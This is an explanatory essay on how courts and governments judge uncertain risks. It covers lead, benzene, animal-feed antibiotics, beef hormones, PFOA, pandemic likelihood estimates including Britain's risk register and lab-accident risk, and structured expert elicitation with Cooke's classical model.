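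In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit voted five to four to uphold a rule from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that EPA could rely on "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies". The court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect", but an agency still could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright cited an earlier ruling that let regulators extrapolate "from mouse to man" to limit workers' exposure to vinyl chloride.

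Wright also rejected the argument that harm had to be probable. Danger could consist of "a lesser risk of a greater harm", and the risk needed to justify regulation was "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". The simple model of the two errors gives nearly the same rule. When a miss is far worse than a false alarm, making the harm ten times worse reduces the probability needed for action to about a tenth of what it was.

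Judge Malcolm Wilkey's dissent argued that the data supported only speculation. Every other government department EPA had asked for comments had criticized its first two papers on lead's health effects. EPA published the third on the same day as the final rule, so those critics had no formal chance to answer it. The majority replied that its job was to check whether EPA's decision was rational, and added that it might also have upheld a decision not to regulate.

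Later evidence supported EPA's decision. As refiners removed lead from gasoline, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, and researchers found harm to children at levels well below the one EPA had treated as a warning sign. Waiting for proof would have exposed more children to lead, though one good outcome does not show how often agencies are right when they act on suggestive evidence.

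### One in a billion and one in a thousand

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Studies had shown that benzene causes leukemia at much higher levels. OSHA had only one relevant study of exposures below 10 ppm. In that study, Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers when it expected 0.2. Chance alone would produce three or more deaths in about one group in 870. But the three workers had probably also handled other chemicals that might cause cancer, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures.

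OSHA based the limit on its policy for carcinogens, not on that study. Under the policy, it presumed that a carcinogen had no safe level unless industry proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage. An industry witness had calculated that the new limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA answered that nobody could draw a reliable dose-response curve, but concluded that the benefits were "likely to be appreciable".

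In 1980, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down OSHA's benzene limit by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, had told a lawyer at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," according to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*. Only four justices supported most of the opinion's reasoning. They held that OSHA must find a "significant risk" before setting a limit, because "'safe' is not the equivalent of 'risk-free.'"

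Stevens illustrated the term with two examples. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, "the risk clearly could not be considered significant". If regularly breathing gasoline vapors containing 2 percent benzene had a one in 1,000 chance of being fatal, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant".

These odds differ by a factor of a million, but the first is for a single drink and the second is for regular exposure. Someone who has ten drinks of water a day for 70 years has about 255,000 drinks, which raises the first risk to about one in 3,900. The two risks then differ by a factor of about four. Anyone who quotes these odds as the boundaries of a legal test should first say how much exposure each one covers.

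The opinion set no threshold and called its requirement "not a mathematical straitjacket". OSHA only had to show that exposure to 10 ppm was more likely than not to present a significant risk, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

EPA's administrator had also used the words "significant risk" when he limited lead, but EPA had examined the evidence on people's actual exposures and made a finding, while OSHA had relied on a presumption. EPA's rule also needed only a rational basis in the evidence, whereas OSHA needed "substantial evidence" and had to satisfy a different statute.

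OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again in 1987, this time with a calculation based largely on data from workers at Ohio factories. It estimated that exposure to 10 ppm over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that exposure to 1 ppm would cause about 10. The justices thus got the kind of number OSHA had called impossible, and it supported the stricter limit. Meanwhile, the law had allowed exposures of 10 ppm for nine more years.

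The same test worked against regulation in another industry. According to a Department of Justice brief, experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills had biological effects similar to those of dust in cotton textile mills, and all of them recommended medical checks for the workers. OSHA still found too little evidence of a significant risk that stricter limits would reduce. The similarity was a reason to monitor the workers, but it did not show how large their risk was.

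### Antibiotics in animal feed

In 1998 the European Union banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Officials feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to it, that the resistance would spread to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would stop working.

Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, describes how little anyone had established about the risk from virginiamycin. Denmark, the first country to ban it, acknowledged that its doctors did not yet use the related medicines and that there was no acute threat. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and needed figures on how much resistance came from livestock to complete an assessment. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats as new evidence that resistance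 could spread from animals to people, but the committee replied that it contained nothing new.

In case T-13/99, which Pfizer lost, the EU's Court of First Instance ruled in 2002 that officials did not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk" but could not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They first had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. To reject their own committee's conclusions, they had to give reasons of a scientific standard "at least commensurate with that of the opinion". Elected and politically accountable bodies, rather than scientists, would then decide how much risk society should accept.

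Nobody in the case had to state a probability. The judges looked for evidence at each step from the feed to the patient, and they gave weight to the fact that resistance is almost impossible to reverse once it spreads. This test was stricter than the one in the collider case, where German judges had asked for a coherent account, but officials could still meet it with evidence that went beyond conjecture and fell well short of proof. Judges who defer to officials on such evidence will seldom overturn a ban, so the main protection against a poorly supported ban is the officials' duty to answer the committee's objections in writing.

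### Hormones in beef and a one-in-a-million estimate

The EU also banned beef from cattle treated with any of six growth hormones. The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members must base food safety rules on a risk assessment. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on the dispute in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998).

The Appellate Body held that some theoretical uncertainty always remains, since "science can never provide absolute certainty" that a substance will never do harm. Such uncertainty could not justify a ban. A government needed an ascertainable risk, but the Appellate Body found nothing in the treaty that set a minimum size for that risk.

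Dr. George Lucier, a scientist who advised the lower panel, estimated that about 110,000 of every million women in the United States, Canada and Europe would develop breast cancer, and that one of those cases would come from eating meat from hormone-treated cattle. The lower panel described this risk as between zero and one in a million and dismissed it as "not a scientifically identified risk".

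The Appellate Body rejected Lucier's estimate because he had not based it on studies of hormone residues in meat. Studies that did examine those residues had found the meat safe if farmers used the hormones properly. The Appellate Body did not treat Lucier's number as too small, and it calculated in a footnote that up to 371 people in the EU could get cancer if he was right. It multiplied by the EU's whole population of 371 million, although Lucier was speaking of women, so the figure should be about half as large.

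A survey of patients could not have detected one extra case per million women, because 110,000 cases were expected anyway and chance alone can easily move that total by several hundred. Lucier's estimate could still have been right, but to persuade others he needed to show the calculation, starting with how much hormone the meat contained and how much cancer each unit of hormone caused.

The EU also tried read-across for one of the hormones, MGA. It had no studies of MGA but argued that it mimics progesterone, which scientists had studied. The Appellate Body replied that nobody had shown how closely the two were related or what MGA residues do to people. The United States and Canada, which wanted to use the hormone, had their own material on MGA that might have settled the question, but they refused to share it because it was confidential.

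The Appellate Body did allow risk assessments to consider the danger that farmers would misuse the hormones, which the lower panel had excluded. It said an assessment could cover the world "where people live and work and die". The EU lost on this point too, because it had named the danger without assessing it. It kept its ban anyway, and the United States imposed tariffs on European products in 1999.

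The EU faced reassuring scientific reports in both disputes. It could answer them in the antibiotics case with an experiment on the very transfer it feared, but in the hormones case it had only general evidence that such hormones can cause cancer.

### The C8 Science Panel

In each of these cases, the parties argued about the test after they knew the evidence. People who lived near a DuPont factory in West Virginia dealt with the test first. They had sued over PFOA, also called C8, which the factory had released into their drinking water. Rats given high doses had developed tumors, but there was little evidence about its effects on people.

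Under the settlement, which a court approved in 2005, three epidemiologists accepted by both sides would decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to PFOA. This meant that a connection between PFOA and the disease among the residents was more likely than not. If the panel found a probable link, DuPont would no longer dispute that PFOA could cause the disease, though it could still dispute that PFOA had caused a particular person's illness. If the panel found none, the residents would give up their claims over that disease.

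A separate project, paid for by the settlement, collected medical histories and blood samples from about 69,000 people. The panel estimated their past exposure from the factory's emissions and their addresses, compared disease rates at different exposures, and reviewed other research. By 2012 it had considered more than 50 diseases and found probable links to six conditions:

- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
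- ulcerative colitis
- thyroid disease
- high cholesterol
- high blood pressure in pregnancy

It found no probable link to many others, including diabetes, stroke and coronary heart disease.

Some of the evidence was thin. In the panel's main cancer study, the quarter of residents with the highest exposure had about three times the testicular cancer rate of the quarter with the lowest, but this came from fewer than 20 cases. The animal tests had only partly predicted the effects in people. PFOA caused tumors of the liver, pancreas and testes in rats, but the testicular tumors were a different type from most testicular tumors in men.

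The agreement worked because neither side could choose its own experts or change the test once the results came in, and because each stood to lose from an unfavorable answer. The work still took seven years and needed tens of thousands of people who had already been exposed. Opposing parties could agree on judges, a test and consequences in the same way for a harm that has not happened, but they would need a different kind of evidence.

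### The risks of acting

The precautionary principle lets governments act against severe or irreversible harm when scientists are too uncertain to complete an assessment. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, note that it underpins EU environmental law and now extends to public health and consumer safety. Critics, including the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that action has risks too. If a government bans a product, people will switch to another that may be more harmful, so a government that tried to avoid every possible harm could neither ban the product nor allow it.

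The history of gasoline supports the critics. When refiners stopped using lead, many replaced it with an additive called MTBE, which also reduced smog. But many underground fuel tanks leaked, and before 2000 the MTBE from tens of thousands of them had polluted groundwater across the United States (McGarity 2019, *MTBE*).

Defenders reply that regulators should examine the substitute with the same care. The Clean Air Act already contained a version of this rule. Before prohibiting an additive, EPA had to find that a replacement would not produce equally dangerous emissions. But the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the rule applied to prohibitions, and EPA was only reducing lead. The rule also covered only emissions, while MTBE caused harm by leaking into the ground. McGarity identifies five points at which EPA or Congress could have prevented or greatly reduced the crisis, so the case also supports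 broader precaution.

Another reply is that a mistaken ban is easier to undo than a mistaken approval. The EU described its antibiotics ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. If the ban was a mistake, Pfizer would have lost sales and farmers some growth in their animals until officials lifted it, whereas wrongly allowing the antibiotics might have meant that doctors permanently lost a group of medicines. This difference justifies a temporary ban only if somebody continues the research and officials are willing to change their minds.

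Under either reply, a regulator still has to count the cost of acting. OSHA put the recurring cost of its 1978 benzene limit at $34 million a year. If the industry witness's estimate of the deaths it would prevent was right, preventing each death would cost more than $100 million, even without the initial investment. If the limit prevented 30 deaths a year, the cost would be about $1 million per death. The case for the limit therefore depended on how many deaths it would prevent, which OSHA had declined to estimate.

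The objection defeats a rule that governments must ban whatever might conceivably cause harm, but none of the four rulings adopted such a rule. The objection is much weaker against a regulator who has evidence of a specific danger, has examined the likely substitutes and has compared the consequences of both errors.

### American and European rules in 2026

In American law, the standard for judging risk still differs by statute. OSHA must find a significant risk, and it regards one death per 1,000 workers over a working life as clearly significant. In 1977 Congress wrote the lead ruling's approach into the Clean Air Act, which lets EPA act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Since 2016 EPA has also had to decide whether each new industrial chemical presents an unreasonable risk before a company may manufacture it. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to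 stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Wright gave great deference to EPA's reading of "will endanger", which a judge today could uphold only after finding it the best reading.

The EU puts more of the burden on companies, which generally must submit safety data before they sell a chemical in large quantities. It has banned all antibiotics as growth promoters since 2006. Courts can also apply the precautionary principle against EU officials who are too permissive. In 2007, the court that had ruled against Pfizer annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat. Leonelli (2020), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle as a limit on officials' discretion.

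The EU is stricter than the US on some chemicals and less strict on others. Its workplace limit for benzene has been 0.2 ppm since April 2026, while OSHA's is still 1 ppm. In drinking water, however, the EU has since January 2026 allowed a combined 100 parts per trillion of 20 chemicals in PFOA's family. EPA's 2024 rule allows only 4 parts per trillion of PFOA, though in 2025 the agency proposed giving water suppliers until 2031 to comply. EPA set its health goal for PFOA at zero because it considers the chemical a likely carcinogen with no known safe dose, and chose 4 parts per trillion as the lowest feasible limit. OSHA reasoned in much the same way about benzene in 1978, but the drinking water statute expressly tells EPA to set its limit as close to the health goal as is feasible.

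## How governments estimate the chance of a severe pandemic

Health officials estimate the chance of a severe pandemic from past epidemics, simulations and expert judgment because nobody can test a virus that has not yet emerged.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus of a type that normally infected pigs, and one of them died. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. By March investigators had found 13 sick soldiers and signs of infection in up to 500 recruits, but no spread between people elsewhere.

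*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the government's response from files and interviews. On March 10 a committee of outside experts met at the Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, though the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely. They did not discuss these figures, which they regarded as personal judgments rather than scientific facts. They agreed that a pandemic was possible, and few expected it to be as severe as the one in 1918.

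Officials then made the danger sound more certain as they passed the message upward. CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote of a "strong possibility" in a memo that proposed vaccinating the whole population. When David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, asked for the probability, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean more than zero and considered that enough to act on. The same morning he wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford also heard that the probability was unknown. Mathews's top health official, Theodore Cooper, declined to give a number, although he once offered "one to 99". On March 24 Ford asked a room of scientists for objections, heard none, and announced a $135 million program.

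Mathews had merged the chance that the virus would spread with the chance that it would be as deadly as in 1918. An expert who gave each a 2 percent chance would have put the chance of both at one in 2,500. At 20 percent each, the chance of both would have been one in 25.

Officials might have gone ahead with the program even if they had been given a numerical probability. Mathews said later that no official could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2 or 5 percent chance had been too low to spend money on. The arithmetic partly supports him, because making the vaccine was reasonable even if a pandemic was very unlikely. If the chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people was one in 2,500, the expected toll was 400 deaths. If the vaccine had prevented all those deaths, the program would have cost about $340,000 for each one. At a chance of one in 25, it would have cost about $3,400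 for each one.

Giving the vaccine to everyone was a separate decision. The vaccine was later linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Studies found about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 2,000 cases if all 213 million Americans had taken the vaccine. That harm is serious relative to 400 expected deaths but small relative to 40,000.

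Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, had asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected storage because flu could spread through a city in the two weeks the vaccine took to work. An explicit probability would have been most useful here, since officials could have lowered it with each month without new cases.

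The pandemic never came. Vaccinations began on October 1, and officials suspended them on December 16, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg found that doctors, journalists and members of Congress overwhelmingly remembered the program as a "fiasco" or worse. They thought the effect on the general public was small, but nobody had good information about it. Experts inside CDC had told CBS News that mass vaccination was unjustified, and some of the network's journalists still believed the program was political.

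The program also complicated the response to a different flu that broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977. The only vaccine against that flu was in doses that also contained the swine flu vaccine, and officials had withdrawn those doses. Mathews's successor had to decide whether to release them and chose to do so.

### Fitting a curve to past epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, including death tolls for 182. They stopped at 1945 because vaccines and drugs ended many later epidemics. They defined an epidemic's intensity as its deaths per year divided by the world's population. The 1918 flu killed 5.7 people per 1,000 per year, and Covid-19 killed about 0.33.

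The researchers fitted a curve from extreme value theory and found that it had a heavy tail, so the probability of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity rises. Among severe epidemics, the chance of exceeding an intensity *i* is roughly proportional to *i*⁻⁰·⁷¹, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

An annual probability also depends on how many epidemics begin each year. If *n* begin, and each has a chance *H* of exceeding a given intensity, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *H*)ⁿ. The researchers averaged this chance over the yearly numbers of epidemics recorded from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that an epidemic as intense as Covid-19 occurs about once in 129 years and one as intense as the 1918 flu about once in 877 years.

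These are corrected figures. Marani and colleagues originally published 59 and 400 years, which people still quote. The original 95 percent interval for a repeat of 1918 ran from 332 to 489 years, so it excluded the corrected value. The interval allowed for historical death tolls that were wrong by up to half, but not for an error in the analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had warned that reported risks can leave out this kind of error.

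The paper's best-known figure was a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like Covid-19 in one's lifetime. The correction reduced it to 17 percent, though the paper's summary still gives 38. The calculation was for a pandemic eight times as intense as Covid-19, which is how intense the researchers thought Covid-19 might have been without lockdowns and other measures. A pandemic as intense as Covid-19 actually was, at a rate of one in 129 years, has a 54 percent chance of occurring over a century.

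The results depend heavily on how often new epidemics begin. That rate has changed since 1600, so the annual probability of an epidemic like the one in 1918 has varied between 0.11 and 0.89 percent. It is now near the bottom of that range. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gave one such epidemic in 235 years from the same records. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the probability of experiencing such an epidemic in a lifetime would rise from 17 to 44 percent.

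### Simulating outbreaks

The other method simulates outbreaks, so it does not need a long record of past disasters. An analyst makes assumptions about how often new viruses pass from animals to people, how easily they spread, how many of the infected die and how well governments respond. A computer then uses these assumptions to simulate many years of possible outbreaks. If 2,500 of 100,000 simulated years contain a pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19, the estimated annual probability of such a pandemic is 2.5 percent.

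*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) used such simulations and put that probability at 2 to 3 percent a year, or once every 33 to 50 years. This is about three times the estimate from historical records. Part of the gap may come from the difference between measuring total deaths and measuring deaths per year, because a slow pandemic can match Covid-19 on the first but not the second. The historical curve also combines many kinds of disease from before modern medicine and air travel, while the simulations of respiratory pandemics cover new flu viruses and coronaviruses.

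The gap is wider for larger pandemics. *Pandemic risk*, a study of expected losses, cites an insurance-industry model that put the annual chance of a flu outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5 to 1 percent. That is four to nine times the corrected figure from Marani and colleagues.

Madhav and colleagues also estimated that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. If Covid-19 killed about 20 million people, one such pandemic every 40 years would account for only 500,000 deaths a year. Most of the average must therefore come from rarer and much larger pandemics, about which there is the least evidence.

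Doubling the assumed number of new viruses that reach people would roughly double the number of simulated pandemics, so this method, like the historical one, is sensitive to the rate of emergence. An advantage is that analysts can change one assumption, such as the speed of vaccination, and estimate how many deaths that would prevent. But agreement with past pandemics is weak evidence for the assumptions, because there have been few pandemics.

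### Britain's reasonable worst case

British officials plan for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of a danger that they find plausible after excluding highly unlikely extremes. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how they rate its likelihood. For accidents and natural hazards, they estimate the chance that the scenario will occur within five years and place it in one of five bands: below 0.2 percent, 0.2 to 1 percent, 1 to 5 percent, 5 to 25 percent, or above 25 percent.

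Before Covid-19, officials based the likelihood of a pandemic on a count of past pandemics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, quotes a briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018. The briefing put the likelihood of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and the deaths in a reasonable worst case at 750,000.

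Three events in a century are consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 to 9 per century. The briefing also paired the frequency of all flu pandemics with the death toll of an exceptionally bad one. Even the 1918 pandemic killed only about 230,000 people in Britain. Mathews had combined spread and severity in much the same way in 1976.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry was more critical of the scenarios than of the probability. The national assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 contained two scenarios for new human diseases: a flu pandemic that killed at least 750,000 people, and an outbreak of a different disease that killed about 200, or up to 1,000 in the 2016 version. The health department had based the smaller scenario on the SARS coronavirus outbreak of 2002–03, although its advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond such an event. Nobody planned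 for a coronavirus pandemic, and Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

The department had treated SARS as the worst such a virus could do, when it could have treated it as a precursor and asked what would happen if a similar virus spread more easily. Several witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. The Inquiry rejected this because SARS and MERS, another deadly coronavirus, had made a larger outbreak foreseeable.

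Planners had also assumed that mass illness and death were unavoidable in a pandemic. They prepared to cope with the casualties but gave too little thought to testing, contact tracing and isolation, which might have prevented many of them. They did not assess the harm that emergency measures could do. Lockdown was partly responsible for a 25 percent fall in Britain's economic output between February and April 2020. The Inquiry also found that planners had overlooked many people made vulnerable by poverty or poor health.

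The Inquiry recommended a wider range of scenarios and said that officials should give likelihood less weight. Katharine Hammond, who had run the office responsible for the assessments, had testified that it lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Giving likelihood less weight is sensible when an estimate could be several times too high or too low, since a rare disaster can still justify preparation. But officials need some idea of likelihood to divide a budget between pandemics and floods, or to decide when they have enough scenarios.

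### What the register changed

From 2022 the government used a more general pandemic scenario, which the Cabinet Office describes as a respiratory pandemic with an "unassumed transmission route" that kills 2.5 percent of those who fall ill. In the 2025 register's worst case, half the population falls ill and 840,000 people die if nobody acts to limit the spread, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*. The strategy also organizes preparations by how diseases spread, which makes them less dependent on guessing which virus will cause the next pandemic. BCI's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025) reports that the register's editors began updating risks whenever new evidence justified it.

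The 2026 register includes unknown pathogens, or "disease X", and gives a pandemic a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years. The estimates above fall into different bands:

| Source and event | Chance per year | Chance over five years | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, as intense as Covid-19 | 0.8% | 4% | 1–5% |
| Madhav and colleagues, as deadly as Covid-19 | 2–3% | 10–14% | 5–25% |
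| British briefing, any flu pandemic | 3% | 14% | 5–25% |
| Marani and colleagues, as intense as 1918 | 0.11% | 0.6% | 0.2–1% |
| Insurance-industry model, flu on the scale of 1918 | 0.5–1% | 2.5–5% | 1–5% |

The official band of 5 to 25 percent fits two of the estimates for pandemics in general or on the scale of Covid-19. It looks high for the full worst case of 840,000 deaths, because that would be about 1.2 percent of the population, not far below the share of the world's people who died in the 1918 pandemic. Readers of the register could easily take the band as the chance of that many deaths.

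The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) took a narrower approach a month earlier, with separate scenarios for flu and coronavirus pandemics. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026) bases likelihood on precedents, models, expert judgment and existing protections. UKHSA expects a disease X to resemble one of its scenarios, but considered its method inappropriate for "an entirely hypothetical threat". The register uses a similar method, so British officials disagree about whether such a method can produce a likelihood for an unknown disease.

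### Pandemics that start in a laboratory

The historical record is even less useful for estimating the chance that a laboratory accident will cause a pandemic. Many scientists suspect that the 1977 flu pandemic began in a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the virus was almost identical to strains from around 1950. Scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. Concern is greatest about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading through the air between mammals. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for such experiments on flu, SARS and MERS viruses while it commissioned a risk assessment.

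Scientists had already reached very different figures. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby counted four accidental infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years at secure American laboratories, a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5 to 60 percent chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, which gave a pandemic risk of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory per year. The virologist Ron Fouchier, whose laboratory had done some of the disputed experiments, accounted for his laboratory's extra precautions and calculated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. Even a tiny chance that some precaution would fail in an unexpected way would outweigh a risk that small.

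Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, completed the government's assessment in 2016. Laboratories had kept too few records of human error for Gryphon to calculate reliably how often an accident would infect someone. The firm borrowed some error rates from other industries and focused on the risk of modified viruses relative to their natural counterparts. The unknown escape rate cancels out when one risk is divided by the other, as shared errors do in climate attribution.

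Critics objected that a ratio does not show whether an experiment is safe enough to allow. A tenfold increase may be acceptable from one in a billion but probably not from one in 10,000. The borrowed error rates also raised the reference class problem, because a reactor operator and a scientist handling infected ferrets make different mistakes. Gryphon described the benefits of the research without putting numbers on them, so officials could not weigh them directly against the risks.

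The government's advisers still used the assessment to identify a small group of experiments that needed extra review. Funding resumed under a new review process in December 2017. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause on dangerous research of this kind until officials had written a new policy.

Rough probabilities were good enough to justify making a vaccine in 1976 and to rank pandemics among Britain's gravest risks, but planners could not use them to predict which virus would come or to judge whether a particular experiment was safe. For decisions that officials can revise, such as when to start vaccinating, a probability is most useful if they agree beforehand what evidence would change it and what they would then do.

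## Structured expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed, documented procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities and, usually, combining them. The 1976 flu committee had no such procedure, and its members never discussed their private estimates. An elicitation would have recorded each member's estimate and the reasons for it before anyone wrote a memo.

### Problems with informal opinion

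Words such as "strong possibility" mean different things to different people. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan reports that when leading members of EPA's Science Advisory Board put numbers on words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000.

People who give numerical estimates are usually overconfident. If they state ranges that they are 98 percent sure contain the true answer, about 2 percent of the true answers should fall outside those ranges. Morgan cites 21 studies, covering more than 10,000 questions in total, in which the share outside was generally much higher. Physicists have made the same mistake. For more than two decades, the margins of error on the recommended values for the speed of light excluded the value accepted today.

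Overconfidence comes partly from anchoring, or starting from a first number and adjusting it too little. In a meeting, that number may come from the most senior or most confident person. Others may keep their doubts to themselves, so when President Ford asked for objections in 1976 and heard none, the silence showed little about what each scientist in the room believed.

Whoever picks the experts can influence the answer, and selecting them by credentials does little to prevent this. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports that in many fields, experience, education and colleagues' recommendations do not predict how well someone makes judgments under uncertainty. Selecting on these criteria can also produce a panel whose members share the same background and biases.

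### The steps of a protocol

The organizers first write questions that have exact answers. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 experts in 2018 how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea. They specified the temperature, the year and the baseline, but still had to discard two experts' answers because one had defined the physical processes differently and the other had misread the baseline.

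The next step is to choose the panel. Morgan aims to include every major school of thought in a field rather than poll a representative sample. Organizers should also publish the experts' funding, employers and public positions so that an opponent can judge whether the panel leans one way.

Experts then practice giving probabilities. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends this because health professionals seldom have much training in probability.

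Each expert answers in private. Morgan asks for the extremes first and the best estimate last, so that the expert cannot anchor on it. In one example, a colleague says that the drive to the airport takes at most 45 minutes. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, he remembers a 60-minute trip on which he missed his flight, and raises his maximum to 65. Morgan also brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out a study that conflicts with an expert's answer. Sometimes the expert has forgotten the study, but more often the expert knows it and has a reason to distrust it, which the interviewer can record.

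In most protocols the experts then discuss their differences and revise their answers in private. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* reports the effect stated in its title among experts who assessed risks to bays in New Zealand. Greater uncertainty is an improvement if the experts were initially overconfident. But discussion does not always have much effect. Few of the ice-sheet experts changed any answers after they saw the provisional results.

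Experts' answers are easy to combine incorrectly. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) describe two experts, one with a 90 percent range of 0 to 1 and the other with a range of 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions keeps both original ranges plausible. In a real elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

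Finally, the organizers publish the answers and the reasons for them. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends written reasons because they make biases easier to notice and unusual answers easier to interpret. Many studies list the experts' names but identify their answers only by number. This lets experts disagree with their employers, but it prevents an opponent from checking whether an answer matches the expert's interests.

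### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke and his colleagues developed the classical model in the 1980s to give more weight to experts who perform well on a test. The test consists of seed questions from the experts' field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke 2016) sets out the method in full.

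For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These are the values that the expert thinks the true answer has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. They divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares that actually fall in each interval, the mismatch is

*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/0.05) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/0.45) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/0.45) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/0.05)

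*I* is zero if the shares match perfectly. If the expert's percentiles are right and the *N* answers are independent, 2*N* × *I* approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the expert's 2*N* × *I*. A score near 1 means the results fit the expert's probabilities well, and a score near 0 means such results would be very unlikely if those probabilities were right.

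Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Below 5% | 5–50% | 50–95% | Above 95% | 2*N* × *I* | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

Expert A's 90 percent ranges contain eight of the ten answers, close to the expected nine, while Expert B's contain only three.

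Calibration alone would reward vagueness. An expert who gave enormous ranges, and so caught five answers on each side of the median and none outside, would score 0.55. The model therefore also measures information, which is higher when an expert concentrates the probability in a narrow range. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10 percent at each end. If *r*₁ to *r*₄ are the fractions of this width that an expert's four intervals occupy, the information score for that question is

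0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/*r*₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/*r*₄)

The analyst averages this over all the questions. Suppose the full range typically runs from 0 to 100, A's percentiles fall at 20, 50 and 80, and B's fall at 45, 50 and 55. A's information score is then 0.23 and B's is 1.76, nearly eight times as high.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores if the calibration score reaches a chosen cut-off, and zero otherwise. A's product is 0.19 and B's is 0.00017, so A would have about 1,000 times as much influence as B without a cut-off, and B has no influence with a cut-off of 0.01. Calibration scores often differ by many orders of magnitude, while information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor, so an expert cannot gain much weight by sounding certain.

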